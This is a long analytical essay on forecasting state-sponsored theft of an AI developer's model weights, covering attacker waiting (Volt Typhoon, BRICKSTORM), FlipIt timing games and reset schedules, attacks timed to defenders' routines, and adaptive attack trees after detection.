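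| Attacker's position at the start | Mean time left | By day 30 | By day 90 | By day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the network | 180 days | 2% | 21% | 59% |
| Inside the network | 120 days | 11% | 47% | 80% |
| At the weight store | 30 days | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |

An attacker who has completed the first two steps and reached the weight store before a 90-day period begins has a 95% chance of stealing the weights within that period, compared with 21% for an attacker who starts outside. The attacker at the store has a 21% chance of stealing them within the first week.

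A Markov chain can start in any state, so it can easily represent an attacker who already has access, but the developer does not know which starting state to choose. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker is already at the store, and otherwise assumes an outsider, the chance of theft within 90 days rises from 21% to 29%. That 10% has to come from searching the network, or from a judgement about how much a search would miss, because measurements of how long attack steps take cannot supply it.

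Waiting complicates the forecast further. Suppose the attacker at the store will copy the weights only when the right moment comes, which happens at random every three years on average. The chance of theft in the next 90 days is then only 5%, but it rises to 95% once the moment comes. The 5% figure is correct as an average over all the times when the developer might make the forecast, but it is far too low when the developer has just finished training the model that the attacker was waiting for.

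### Volt Typhoon

The strongest documented case of deliberate waiting is Volt Typhoon, the security industry's name for a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*).

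The agencies assess that Volt Typhoon wants to be able to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. They infer this intent mainly from the intruders' targets and from what the intruders did and did not do. China denies involvement.

The intruders' behaviour fits holding access in reserve better than ordinary espionage. Once they had working accounts, they did little except explore the network. They returned to the same organisations over several years, apparently to check that their access still worked. In one case, they probably copied the database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. Repeated copying would keep the stolen credentials current, so they probably planned to use them later. They also took diagrams of electrical switchgear and control systems, which would be useful for sabotage.

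Maintaining access is hard to place in an attack tree. Stealing a new set of passwords takes effort and risks detection, but it preserves the results of earlier steps rather than completing a new step towards the goal. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the attacker does this work to keep persistence high.

The dates of Volt Typhoon's intrusions don't show when the group was working and when it was waiting. At one water utility, it moved through four servers over nine months, and the last server was next to the systems that control equipment. The group may have worked hard in some of those months and been idle in others. Patience explains why it did not use its access for disruption, but it kept that access for five years because defenders did not discover it.

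A shared trigger would also break the assumption that attacks are independent. Suppose the group holds access at ten utilities and each year has a one-in-three chance of deciding to attack any given one. The chance of all ten attacks in the same year would be about 1 in 59,000 if the decisions were independent, but 1 in 3 if one crisis would trigger them all. The quiet years would contain almost no disruption, so a model fitted to them might put both probabilities close to zero.

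Volt Typhoon may not have to break into utilities itself. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, identified a separate group that breaks in and hands the access over to Volt Typhoon. Dragos calls this group Sylvanite. An analyst who starts timing an intrusion when Volt Typhoon appears in the logs will miss the time Sylvanite spent getting in.

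### Espionage that nobody noticed

Long access is weaker evidence of waiting when the attacker has something to steal every day. The BRICKSTORM campaign, named after the backdoor its operators install, is an example. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders remained undetected for 393 days on average. Google links them to China, and their victims included law firms, software providers and other technology companies.

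Most of this delay arose because the intruders put their backdoors on network appliances that cannot run standard security software, and many organisations do not monitor these devices or even list them properly. While undetected, the intruders read the email of selected people and downloaded source code repositories. Yoder and colleagues identify no event that the intruders were waiting for, and intruders who collect information continuously do not need to wait for one.

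The 393-day average is also a poor measure of how long the theft took. In many cases, the victims' logs did not go back far enough to show how the intruders got in. Kutscher compares dwell times of nearly 400 days with the common practice of keeping logs for 90 days. In several other cases, someone had already removed the backdoor from the live systems, and investigators found it only in backups. Part of the measured dwell time could therefore have come after the intruders had finished with those systems.

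One copy of the backdoor contained a timer that kept it from contacting its operators until a fixed date months in the future. The operators had installed this copy after the victim began investigating the intrusion, presumably so that it would stay silent until the investigation was over. This is clear evidence of deliberate waiting, but the reason was the defender's response, not an outside crisis. A distribution of waiting times fixed before the attack would not account for the investigation or the delay it caused.

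Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, also stays in networks for a long time but has no obvious need to wait. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA and partner agencies, 2025) describes activity since at least 2021 that partially overlaps with industry reporting on this group. The intruders alter telecommunications companies' routers to keep access, and the stolen data can help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements. Such data is useful every day, so a spy gains little by delaying its collection. CISA called the operation a "deliberate and sustained campaign", a description that also fits an attacker who never pauses.

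The 2021 date applies to the whole campaign, so it does not show how long the intruders had access to any one company. The agencies also describe how the intruders first got in as a critical information gap. In the known cases, the intruders relied on publicly known flaws, and investigators had seen no zero-day exploits.

These intruders may still hold some access in reserve. The NSA notes that they often break into large numbers of exposed devices at once and may return to some of them later. Months could pass before they return, and much of that delay might reflect their priorities rather than the difficulty of the next step. A curve fitted to such delays would then largely measure how the intruders rank their targets.

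In June 2026, the security company Sygnia disclosed an even longer intrusion, which it calls Operation Highland. The China-linked group Velvet Ant had kept access to a large organisation's isolated network since 2016. According to Clubic's *Un groupe lié à la Chine accusé d'avoir espionné un réseau* (2026), the attackers replaced parts of the Linux login system with altered versions that captured users' passwords. Stolen passwords can serve current espionage, future access or both, and no known event triggered further action. Ten years of access strongly suggests that the group could avoid discovery, but it is only weak evidence that the group was holding the access in reserve.

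### Why many attackers do not wait

Many state operations move quickly, and sometimes waiting would be a mistake. Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing of the Stuxnet attack on Iran this way. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day vulnerabilities, any of which someone else might have discovered. If each had a 90% chance of lasting a year and the attack needed all four, the whole attack had only a 66% chance of lasting a year. Stuxnet's stealth, which kept it undetected for 17 months, and the high stakes of Iran's advancing nuclear programme also favoured immediate use.

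Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was fast for a different reason. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it would respond to attacks like Stuxnet, and a response a few years later would have been much less effective. Mistakes in the program suggest that its programmers were in a hurry. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days.

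A rare record of an espionage team's daily work also shows more activity than waiting. Chinese-speaking hackers controlled their malware through public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the repositories preserved every command. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) describes the security company Apiiro's analysis of this record. The hackers sent commands to victims in 23 countries over about two years, an average of more than 100 a day. This average can hide long periods without commands to individual victims, but the log is much better evidence about working time than a discovery date is.

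The log also records one case in which the team relied little on stockpiled tools. On 17 November 2026, it uploaded a Windows exploit to a server reached through a repository that served a Taiwanese opposition party. The team had built the exploit the day before by adapting code that someone else published in July for a flaw Microsoft patched in June. Apiiro could not tell whether the exploit worked. The operation continued after the security company Kaspersky exposed it that month, with an attack on a Philippine government body on 23 November.

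An attacker can move quickly at the start of an operation and still be patient later. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before the patch. The estimate is not specific to states, but it suggests that an attacker who wants to use a new flaw has good reason to get in quickly. The same attacker can then hold the access for a year, so a short time to the first foothold is weak evidence of how long the final theft will take to come.

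An attacker who waits can also lose access. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference in New York that Volt Typhoon's attempt to stay hidden in American networks had failed. According to The Record's *NSA*, Walter said government agencies and private companies had found the group, learned its methods and taught others to detect it. An FBI official added that the publicity had forced Chinese groups to give up some of their methods.

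Dragos's annual report on 2025 was less optimistic. According to The Record, the company found that Volt Typhoon was still active in US utilities, and its chief executive, Rob Lee, said that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites. The NSA has a reason to advertise success, and Dragos sells the kind of protection it says utilities lack, but both could still be largely right. The group may have lost most of the access that defenders looked for, while keeping access at small water utilities that don't have the skills to look.

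An attacker's decision to wait therefore depends heavily on the risk of detection. Axelrod and Iliev's formula can turn a detection rate into a threshold for acting. If defenders find hidden access at a constant rate and take five years on average, the access has an 82% chance of lasting one year. With the same die, discount factor and stealth as before, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher, which takes two years on average. If better monitoring cuts the mean time to detection to one year, the chance of the access lasting a year falls to 37%, and the attacker should act at once.

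The attacker will make that switch only if it notices the new monitoring. Otherwise it will keep waiting for a 4, and its chance of losing the access before using it rises from 15% to 39%. The same improvement in monitoring can therefore lead to an earlier attack or end the access before an attack, depending on whether the attacker knows about it.

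## Attackers who time their actions to the defender's routines

Companies do much of their security work on a schedule. They may change passwords every 90 days, install patches once a month and have few security staff on duty at weekends. An attacker who learns the schedule can act just after a password change or just before a long weekend. An ordinary timing model leaves this out, because the time a given attack step takes follows the same probability distribution whatever the date.

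### The FlipIt game

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker compete to control one resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which takes effect instantly and always works. For example, the defender might reset a password, and the attacker might steal the new one. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player finds out who was in control only by moving.

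Moves cost something, which stops both players from moving constantly. The game measures this cost in time, so a move with a cost of 5 days is worth making only if it gains more than five days of control. Over the long run, each player tries to maximise

benefit = share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per day)

Van Dijk and colleagues compare several ways of choosing when to move:

- A periodic player moves at fixed intervals, such as every 30 days, after a random start date.
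- An exponential player draws each interval from an exponential distribution.
- A last-move player learns, with each move, exactly when the opponent last moved, and can use this to time the next move.

The first two attackers follow a fixed distribution. A last-move attacker adapts to the defender's most recent move. Van Dijk and colleagues consider this realistic for stolen passwords, because an attacker can find out when a password changed by trying the stolen one at different times.

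When neither player learns anything during the game, moving at fixed intervals beats any other strategy that draws its intervals independently from one distribution with the same average. Random intervals do worse because a reset two days after the previous one achieves little, while a 90-day gap gives the attacker plenty of time.

### Monthly resets

In the next example, the defender resets the password to an AI developer's weight store every 30 days on average, and the attacker moves at the same average rate. The table shows the share of time the attacker is in control, before subtracting move costs.

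| Attacker's timing | Resets exactly every 30 days | Resets at exponential intervals, mean 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential intervals, mean 30 days | 37% | 50% |
| Exactly every 30 days, ignoring the resets | 50% | 63% |
| Best use of last-move information | nearly 100% | 63% |

The top row describes a memoryless attacker. When resets are regular, this attacker takes an average of 19 days to regain control after each one, counting intervals with no attack as the full 30 days. The attacker therefore has control for 11 days in 30, or 37% of the time. If the times between resets are also exponentially distributed, the most recent move is equally likely to be either player's, so each has control half the time.

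The bottom row describes an attacker who learns from the resets. Once this attacker knows the date of one regular reset, it can predict all the later ones, strike just after each, and stay in control almost permanently. Knowing when an exponential reset happened does not help the attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best strategy against exponential resets is to move at even intervals, which gives it control 63% of the time in this example.

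An analyst who assumes a memoryless attacker would recommend regular resets because they give the attacker a 37% share rather than 50%. Against an attacker who learns the schedule, regular resets raise that share from 63% to nearly 100%, so the analyst would have recommended the worse defence. Better data on how often the attacker moves would not correct the mistake, because the attacker moves once every 30 days on average in every case.

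FlipIt suits attackers who want lasting control, but an attacker needs to steal model weights only once. For this kind of theft too, regular resets work better against attackers who break in at random times, while exponential resets work better against those who time their break-in to the schedule. If resets come every 30 days on average and copying the weights takes 20 days of uninterrupted access, an attacker who breaks in on a random day has a 33% chance of finishing before the next reset under a regular schedule and a 51% chance under an exponential one. An attacker who breaks in just after a reset is certain to finish under the regular schedule but still has a 51% chance under the exponential one.

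*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, applies the result to real password policies. It calls the common practice of 90-day password resets a poor strategy, partly because the interval is company policy and attackers will generally know it. It recommends random intervals instead.

Random timing does not help much if attacks are cheap. In one paper's example of a corporate email account, a password reset costs $17 and control is worth $2 a day to each side. If a stolen password costs the attacker $4, the defender's best exponential schedule resets the password only every 289 days on average, and the attacker responds by attacking every 35 days. This leaves the attacker in control about 94% of the time. If a stolen password costs $20, the defender should reset every 10 days on average, and the attacker does best by giving up.

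A defender can do better than an exponential schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated a defender who waits a fixed time after each reset, plus an exponentially distributed delay. The fixed wait avoids resets that are wastefully close together, and this schedule raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%, depending on the move costs.

### A good choice and a poor description

A security team can make its resets memoryless by drawing the time between them from an exponential distribution. An attacker will time its own moves that way only if it has a reason to, and none of the cases above provides one. The attacker should move at even intervals if it learns nothing or if the resets are exponential, and just after each reset if they are regular.

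An attacker that expects the defender to look for patterns may have reason to randomise its moves, just as the defender does. For example, an intruder might log in at exponentially distributed intervals to avoid standing out. But this would be weak evidence that its break-ins are also memoryless, since it can still time those to the defender's schedule.

### Attackers who notice a reset at once

Random resets help because the attacker takes a while to discover that it has lost control. A spy who reads a stolen mailbox every morning will notice a new password within a day. If the spy could then retake control instantly, they would hold the mailbox nearly all the time, whether the resets were random or on a fixed schedule.

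*Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) studies attackers who notice every reset immediately but need a random amount of time to break in again. It shows that resetting at regular intervals is the defender's only best response to such attackers, provided that resetting is worthwhile at all. For example, an attacker who starts work after each reset and takes an exponentially distributed time to break in, averaging 10 days, controls the resource 68% of the time if resets come every 30 days, and 75% if they come at exponentially distributed intervals with the same mean. Random intervals are worse for the defender because the attacker is usually in control during the later days of a long interval.

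*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) extends this model to several systems and limited budgets. Regular resets remain a best response if the attacker draws its delay after each reset from a fixed distribution. The paper gives key rotation as an example, since an attacker can easily detect that a stolen key has expired.

The best schedule therefore depends on how often the attacker checks that its access still works. Bowers and colleagues point out that checking a password is risky because a failed login may start an investigation. An attacker who is saving access for a crisis has good reason to check rarely, while one who reads email every day checks each time without extra effort. Random resets should work better against the attacker who is saving access.

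A timing model could be a fairly good description of an attacker who notices resets if its clock restarted at every reset. It would still leave out the decision to stop attacking. Laszka and colleagues prove that an attacker facing regular resets should strike either immediately or never, depending on whether the control it can expect is worth the effort.

With resets every 30 days and break-ins that take 10 days on average, each attack gains about 20 days of control. With resets every 5 days, it gains only 1.1 days. If an attack is worthwhile only when it gains more than three days of control, the attacker gives up under the faster schedule, but a model with a fixed attack rate would still predict that the attacker has control 21% of the time.

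This kind of deterrence is less promising against states. Bowers and colleagues give the example of a company with 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to an attacker, and an attack that costs $10,000 and steals them all. Changing the keys slightly more often than every three months makes the attack unprofitable. If a state valued the keys a hundred times as highly, the company would have to change them about every 22 hours.

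### Learning, impatience and detection

Attackers don't need to know in advance that resets are regular. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a program that learns to play FlipIt by trial and error. At each time step, it either waits or moves. It loses points for moving when it already has control and gains points for taking control back. They prove that, under certain conditions, it eventually learns to move right after an opponent who moves at regular intervals.

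The program learns slowly. Against an opponent who moved every 50 time steps, it needed about 8,000 steps, or 160 of the opponent's moves, even with the fastest settings. If those moves were monthly password resets, learning would take about 13 years. A human team would probably be much faster, since it can read the company's password policy or guess that resets happen on the first of the month.

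*When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) studies a defender who does not know how long attacks take and gradually learns a good reset interval from the attacks it observes. But each attack time is drawn independently from the same distribution, so the attacker never adapts. Recent work often simplifies both sides. For example, *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds insiders to the game, has the defender and the attacker move at regular intervals, partly because this gives linear formulas.

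The original game also assumes that both players are perfectly patient, so a day of control in ten years is worth as much as a day now. In *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues let the players value future control less than present control. The proof that periodic moves beat other strategies then no longer holds as stated. In their comparison, periodic attackers still do better than attackers who move at exponentially distributed intervals, but part of the advantage comes from the technicality that a periodic player's first move occurs, on average, after only half an interval.

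Discounting also allows the game to have up to three equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing alone, though most combinations of costs and patience have only one. In one example with a very patient attacker and a very impatient defender, the attack rate is 0.16, 0.92 or 2.52 per unit of time, depending on the equilibrium. At the lowest rate, the defender never resets. An analyst who knew every parameter in this example exactly still couldn't predict the attack rate to within a factor of 15.

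FlipIt also leaves out the time it takes to attack, detect and respond. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, add all three, following an approach called time-based security. Protection time is how long an attack takes to succeed, detection time is how long the defender needs to discover it after starting a check, and reaction time is how long the defender needs to restore the system. The defender checks the system at regular intervals, and the attacker launches attacks at regular intervals. If the checks are frequent enough, the attacker's share of control is

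(half the time between checks + detection time + reaction time) / time between attacks

If the defender checks every 30 days, the attacker attacks every 180 days, detection takes 10 days and reaction takes 5 days, the attacker controls the system 17% of the time. Protection time does not appear in the formula. In this example, an attack that takes 100 days gives the same result as one that takes 20, because the attacker still holds the system for 30 days on average before the defender restores it. Under a time-to-compromise model, the slower attack would count as a major improvement in security.

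The formula assumes that the attacker ignores the dates of the checks. If the attacker knew them and finished each break-in just after a check, it would keep control for 45 days instead of 30, which would raise its share from 17% to 25%.

Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real data on these times and found very little. Of the 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malware in a public database, only 150 had an exact discovery time. Only five had an exact figure for how long the attackers took to steal data, which they use as a rough measure of protection time.

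### Attacks timed to routines

Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, gave an unusual insider's account in a January 2016 talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*. He advised defenders on how to make such units' work harder. EDUCAUSE's summary of the talk, *Fast-Forward*, stresses that state hackers are very good at waiting for the right moment.

Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* reports Joyce's warning that state hackers look for weaknesses that exist for only hours or days, such as when a company opens its network over a weekend so that a supplier can repair a device remotely. Fortune (2016) reports Joyce's view that waiting for common flaws in unpatched systems is easier and less risky than using zero-day exploits.

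Watching for such openings can matter more than the number of attempts. If a company opens its network for two days at a time, six times a year, an attacker who tries once a month on a random day has a 33% chance of hitting an opening within a year. An attacker who watches the network and has a 50% chance of noticing each opening has a 98% chance of catching at least one. The random attacker's chance depends mainly on how often they try, while the watching attacker's depends mainly on how often the defender creates an opening.

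Joyce's talk is good evidence that state hackers wait for openings. But Joyce described a general practice and gave no figures for how often it succeeds, so the talk can't be used to estimate a rate for a model.

In February 2016, hackers whom the United States has linked to North Korea stole money from Bangladesh's central bank by sending fraudulent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the orders on a Thursday evening, just before Bangladesh's Friday and Saturday weekend. By the time staff in Dhaka understood the problem, the New York bank had closed for its own weekend. The following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, where $81 million had gone. Few Thursdays a year come before such a long gap across all three countries, so the hackers probably chose the date deliberately.

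Attackers can gain time by acting at the start of a weekend. If a security team works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and responds to alarms as soon as someone is in the office, the average delay for an alarm at a random time is about 15 hours, compared with 64 hours for an alarm at 5 p.m. on Friday.

An attacker who needs 48 hours to copy the model weights and sets off an alarm at the start has a 10% chance of finishing if the attack starts at a random time. Modeling the response time as exponential with the same 15-hour average gives a 4% chance. An attacker who starts at 5 p.m. on Friday is certain to finish. Having staff on duty around the clock would remove most of this advantage, but a developer that looked only at its average response time might not see the need for them.

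Farhang and Grossklags give an example from outside computing. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked a passenger flight and landed it in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force could not provide an escort because it did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays. There is no evidence that the hijacker chose the time for this reason, but a more calculating hijacker could have. The example exposes a weakness in their model, which assumes a constant reaction time.

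Attackers can also build a delay into their software. SUNBURST, the backdoor that Russian intelligence hid in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020, stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation before it contacted its operators. Automated security tests often run new software for only minutes, so a delay this long outlasts them. The delay also makes it harder to connect the update with later suspicious traffic.

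SUNBURST is a less serious problem for timing models than the Bangladesh theft. Its programmers set the delay in advance, so a fixed distribution with a minimum of several days could describe it well, though an exponential one could not.

### Operators' own working hours

Attackers also have routines. In 2014, the security company FireEye reported on the tools of APT28, a Russian military hacking group. According to their timestamps, the group's programmers built more than 96% of the samples between Monday and Friday, and more than 89% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone that then covered Moscow. This pattern looks like ordinary office work, although programmers can forge timestamps and do not necessarily build tools during the same hours that their colleagues use them.

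Office hours can be added to a timing model fairly easily, by setting the hazard rate to zero at night and at weekends and keeping it constant during working hours. This hardly changes the forecast for a campaign that lasts months, because every week contains about the same number of working hours. It matters much more for a final theft that takes two days.

Time differences make it harder to tell whether an attacker is exploiting the defender's schedule. When an office worker in Beijing starts at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in winter, it is 5 p.m. on Monday in California. A Chinese team keeping ordinary hours would therefore do most of its work after a Californian company's security staff had gone home, even if it knew nothing about their shifts, so intrusions at night are weak evidence of deliberate timing. It would be stronger evidence if the team worked through its own weekend or public holiday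 to attack while the defender was also off.

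## Attackers who try again after being detected

When a security team finds an intruder, it closes the way in and removes whatever malware it can find. Many timing models treat detection as an absorbing state, so the attack ends there.

Slides on attack trees by Willemson (2010) give one reason for this: a single failed attempt can block the whole attack, for example by putting the attacker in prison. That makes sense for a burglar, or for a spy who has to enter the building. But a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service will probably be back at work the next day. The service still knows how the target's network is laid out, and it may have tools or a second way in that the defender hasn't found.

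### Where detection sends the attacker

The table shows how much this matters for the weight theft. It gives the chance that the attacker has stolen the weights by each date, using the earlier step times and the 365-day mean time to detection.

| What detection does | By day 180 | By day 365 | By day 730 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the attack | 44% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Sends the attacker back outside | 53% | 87% | 99% | 100% |
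| Removes the attacker from the weight store only | 57% | 92% | 99.8% | 100% |

In the second row, the attacker restarts immediately at the same rates. In the third, the attacker keeps a spare foothold inside the network, so only detection at the weight store matters. The result is almost the same as with no detection, which gives 93% by day 365.

The rows are fairly close at six months and far apart at two years, so the assumption matters most for the long campaigns that states can sustain. In the second row, the theft takes 208 days on average. If the attacker stayed away for a year after each eviction, the average would rise only to 336 days, because most campaigns succeed without an eviction.

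A returning attacker may also be faster. If knowing the network halves the time for the first two steps, an attacker who has just lost access needs another 115 days on average, compared with 208 for a newcomer facing the same defences.

A Markov chain can represent an attacker who tries again after being detected, but only if its states record what the attacker knows. "Outside for the first time" and "outside with a map of the network" must be separate states. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten such facts could turn each original state into 1,024.

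Mandiant's *Chinese Espionage Operations Targeting The Visibility Gap* (2024) describes a real case that resembles the third row. New access rules blocked UNC3886, a suspected Chinese espionage group, from a device that manages a company's firewalls. The group still controlled one of the firewalls, so it reached the device from there. It then installed a tool that redirected network traffic around the new rules, and regained access.

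### Twenty attempts

Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts on a developer over five years, one every three months, and each has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

But the 5% might come from doubt about the target. Perhaps the developer is equally likely to be impenetrable to this attacker or open to a 10% chance per attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but 20 attempts now succeed with probability

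0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) = 44%

Repetition helps less here because the attempts share a cause of failure. If the developer is impenetrable, all 20 fail together.

The result also changes when the attacker or the defender learns. The next table adds an attacker whose chance of success rises by half a percentage point after each failure, and a defender who cuts the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth after each failure.

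| Assumption | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at 5% | 5% | 64% | 87% |
| Impenetrable, or open at 10% | 5% | 44% | 49% |
| Attacker learns from each failure | 5% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Defender learns from each failure | 5% | 36% | 39% |

All four rows start from the same 5%, so an estimate for one attempt is little help in predicting how a long campaign will go. It is hard to tell which row applies from records of repeated attacks, such as Holm's data on successive malware intrusions.

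An adaptive attacker would also reconsider after each failure. In the second row, 20 failures reduce the probability that the developer is open from 50% to 11% and lower the chance that the next attempt works to 1.1%. The attacker might well then give up, or switch to a method that would not fail for the same reason. A model that treats attempts as independent would still give the 21st attempt a 5% chance of working.

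### Attack trees for attackers who adapt

Researchers in Estonia have spent years adding this kind of flexibility to attack trees. Their models give each attack step a cost and a chance of success, and give the attacker a prize for reaching the goal. The attacker attacks only if the expected profit is positive. The models don't include time, so they can't be used to predict when an attack will succeed, but they do account directly for failed steps.

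The early models assumed that the attacker launches every chosen step at the same time. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson put the steps in order and let the attacker skip any that earlier results have made pointless. In their example, a thief wants to decrypt a company's secrets. The thief can get the encrypted file by bribing the system administrator or stealing a backup, and can get the password by breaking into the system and installing a keylogger, which records what people type.

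The thief tries the bribe first, then the break-in, the backup and the keylogger. If the break-in fails, the thief stops, because there is no other way to get the password. If the bribe and the break-in both succeed, the thief skips the backup.

Suppose each of the four steps costs $1,000 and has a 50% chance of success. Launching all four costs $4,000, while the thief who can skip steps spends about $2,600 on average. The whole attack has a 19% chance of success either way. Jürgenson and Willemson prove that skipping steps never reduces the attacker's expected profit, and always raises it if every step costs something.

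This is a limited kind of adaptation. The thief fixes the order in advance, cannot retry a failed step, and learns nothing from one step about the chances of another, because the model treats the steps as independent. Jürgenson and Willemson thought that an attacker who could choose freely after each result would be too complicated to analyse with the methods they had.

Buldas and Stepanenko took up that problem in 2012. Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, explains their two main models. In the fully adaptive one, the attacker can choose any remaining step after seeing how the previous ones went, but can try each step only once. Each attempt either succeeds, fails harmlessly, or gets the attacker caught, in which case the attacker pays a penalty and has to stop.

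Their second model allows unlimited retries after a harmless failure, but getting caught still ends the game. If p is the chance of success and q the chance of a harmless failure, the attacker eventually completes the step with probability

p / (1 − q)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a 90% chance of harmless failure and a 5% chance of detection, an attacker who keeps retrying after harmless failures has a 50% chance of eventually succeeding, up from 5% with a single attempt. The chance rises no further because detection is assumed to end the attacker's attempts.

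Buldas and Lenin (2013), in *New Efficient Utility Upper Bounds for the Fully Adaptive Model of Attack Trees*, removed that limit too. Their attacker can retry any step indefinitely and "play on" after getting caught, at the price of a penalty. Every step therefore succeeds in the end. If an attempt costs E on average, including expected penalties, and works with probability p, the step takes 1/p attempts on average and costs

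E / p

The attacker chooses the cheapest set of steps that reaches the goal, and attacks if the prize is worth more than their total cost.

For example, if each attempt at a step in the weight theft costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success, the step costs $2 million on average, and the three steps together cost $6 million. If the weights are worth less than $6 million to the thief, no strategy is profitable.

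### What the upper bounds prove

Buldas and Lenin deliberately make the attacker stronger than any real one, with what Lenin calls "supernatural abilities", including infinite money and time. If this attacker can't make a profit, a weaker one can't either, so the calculation gives an upper bound on what a real attacker could gain. The approach can lead a company to spend too much on security, but it should not make an unsafe system look safe.

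The proof holds only if the tree contains every reasonable attack step, with correct costs and probabilities. It also assumes the attacker wants a profit. A state willing to spend the $1 billion that RAND gives for an OC5 operation presumably values the weights at far more than $6 million. In that case the bound provides no reassurance. It also doesn't estimate when an attack would succeed. The three steps would take 60 attempts on average, or 15 years at one attempt every three months.

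A less obvious problem is that the attacker in Buldas and Lenin's 2013 model learns nothing from failure. A failed attempt leaves the game unchanged, so the best move stays the same. Although the model allows any adaptive strategy, the attacker therefore has no reason to adapt and can do no better than choose a step, repeat it until it works and go on to the next.

If the attacker learns from failures, the bound can be wrong. Suppose the chance of success at each step again starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point after every failure. A step then takes about 11 attempts on average instead of 20, and the whole theft costs about $3.4 million. A thief who values the weights at $5 million would profit, although the calculation with a constant 5% had ruled this out. An analyst could restore the bound by using the highest chance of success the attacker could ever reach, but would have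 to know what that is.

Lenin also studies an attacker with a limited budget. For a single step, the expected profit is the profit with unlimited money multiplied by

1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of attempts the attacker can afford. With p at 5% and money for 20 attempts, this factor is 64%, the same figure as for the 20 independent attempts above.

A budget gives the attacker a reason to adapt. In one example, either of two steps is enough to win €30. One costs €2 and works 30% of the time, and the other costs €3 and works 48% of the time. An attacker with €4 left should try the cheaper step, but one with €5 or more should try the more expensive one.

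Lenin doubts that budgets are worth modelling, because they make the calculation much harder and hardly change the answer once the budget allows many attempts. That is probably right about a state's money, but less clearly right about resources it cannot simply buy more of, such as working exploits for a particular device.

### What attackers did after detection

The best-documented case is UNC4841, a group that Mandiant believes spies for China. Beginning in October 2022, it broke into Barracuda's email security devices through a flaw the company didn't know about. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) gives the dates of what followed.

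Barracuda discovered the intrusions on 19 May 2023 and began releasing patches on 21 May. By the next day, the group had started changing its malware to stop the patches from working. From 22 to 24 May, it carried out frequent operations against victims in at least 16 countries. On 6 June, Barracuda repeated its advice that affected customers replace their devices.

The group seems to have prepared for device replacement too. Mandiant reports that about a week after Barracuda's first public notice, the group began installing a new backdoor that hid in the device's saved settings. In a small number of cases, customers copied those settings to a clean replacement and infected it as well.

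According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant saw two surges of activity after the fix, and the second, in early June, was the most intense of the campaign. Detection appears to have made the attacker work faster for a few weeks. A model that treats detection as final would have predicted no activity after the fix. A model that returns the attacker to an earlier state, with the same rates as before, would have done better, but it would not have predicted the increase in activity.

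Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, in its corporate email on 12 January 2024. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and that it had reached some source code and internal systems. The emails included passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft.

In February, the group also increased some parts of the attack as much as tenfold, including password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Making more guesses doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success proportionally, and Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems the company hosts for customers. But the later attempts clearly weren't independent of the first intrusion, because they used its results.

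The longest of these accounts comes from the British security company Sophos, whose firewalls several linked Chinese groups targeted over about five years. Sophos (2024) says that after it dealt with the first attacks, the attackers brought in more experienced operators, and their malware later became harder to detect.

Several groups took part, so it is hard to tell who was retrying. One team may have given up while another continued with the first team's tools or knowledge. The difference hardly matters to a defender, but a model that follows a single attacker would count one failure and one unrelated new attack.

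All three accounts come from companies that had reason to keep watching and to publish. An attacker who gives up after detection leaves no second attempt to report, so these cases are good evidence that state attackers sometimes return but don't reliably indicate how often.

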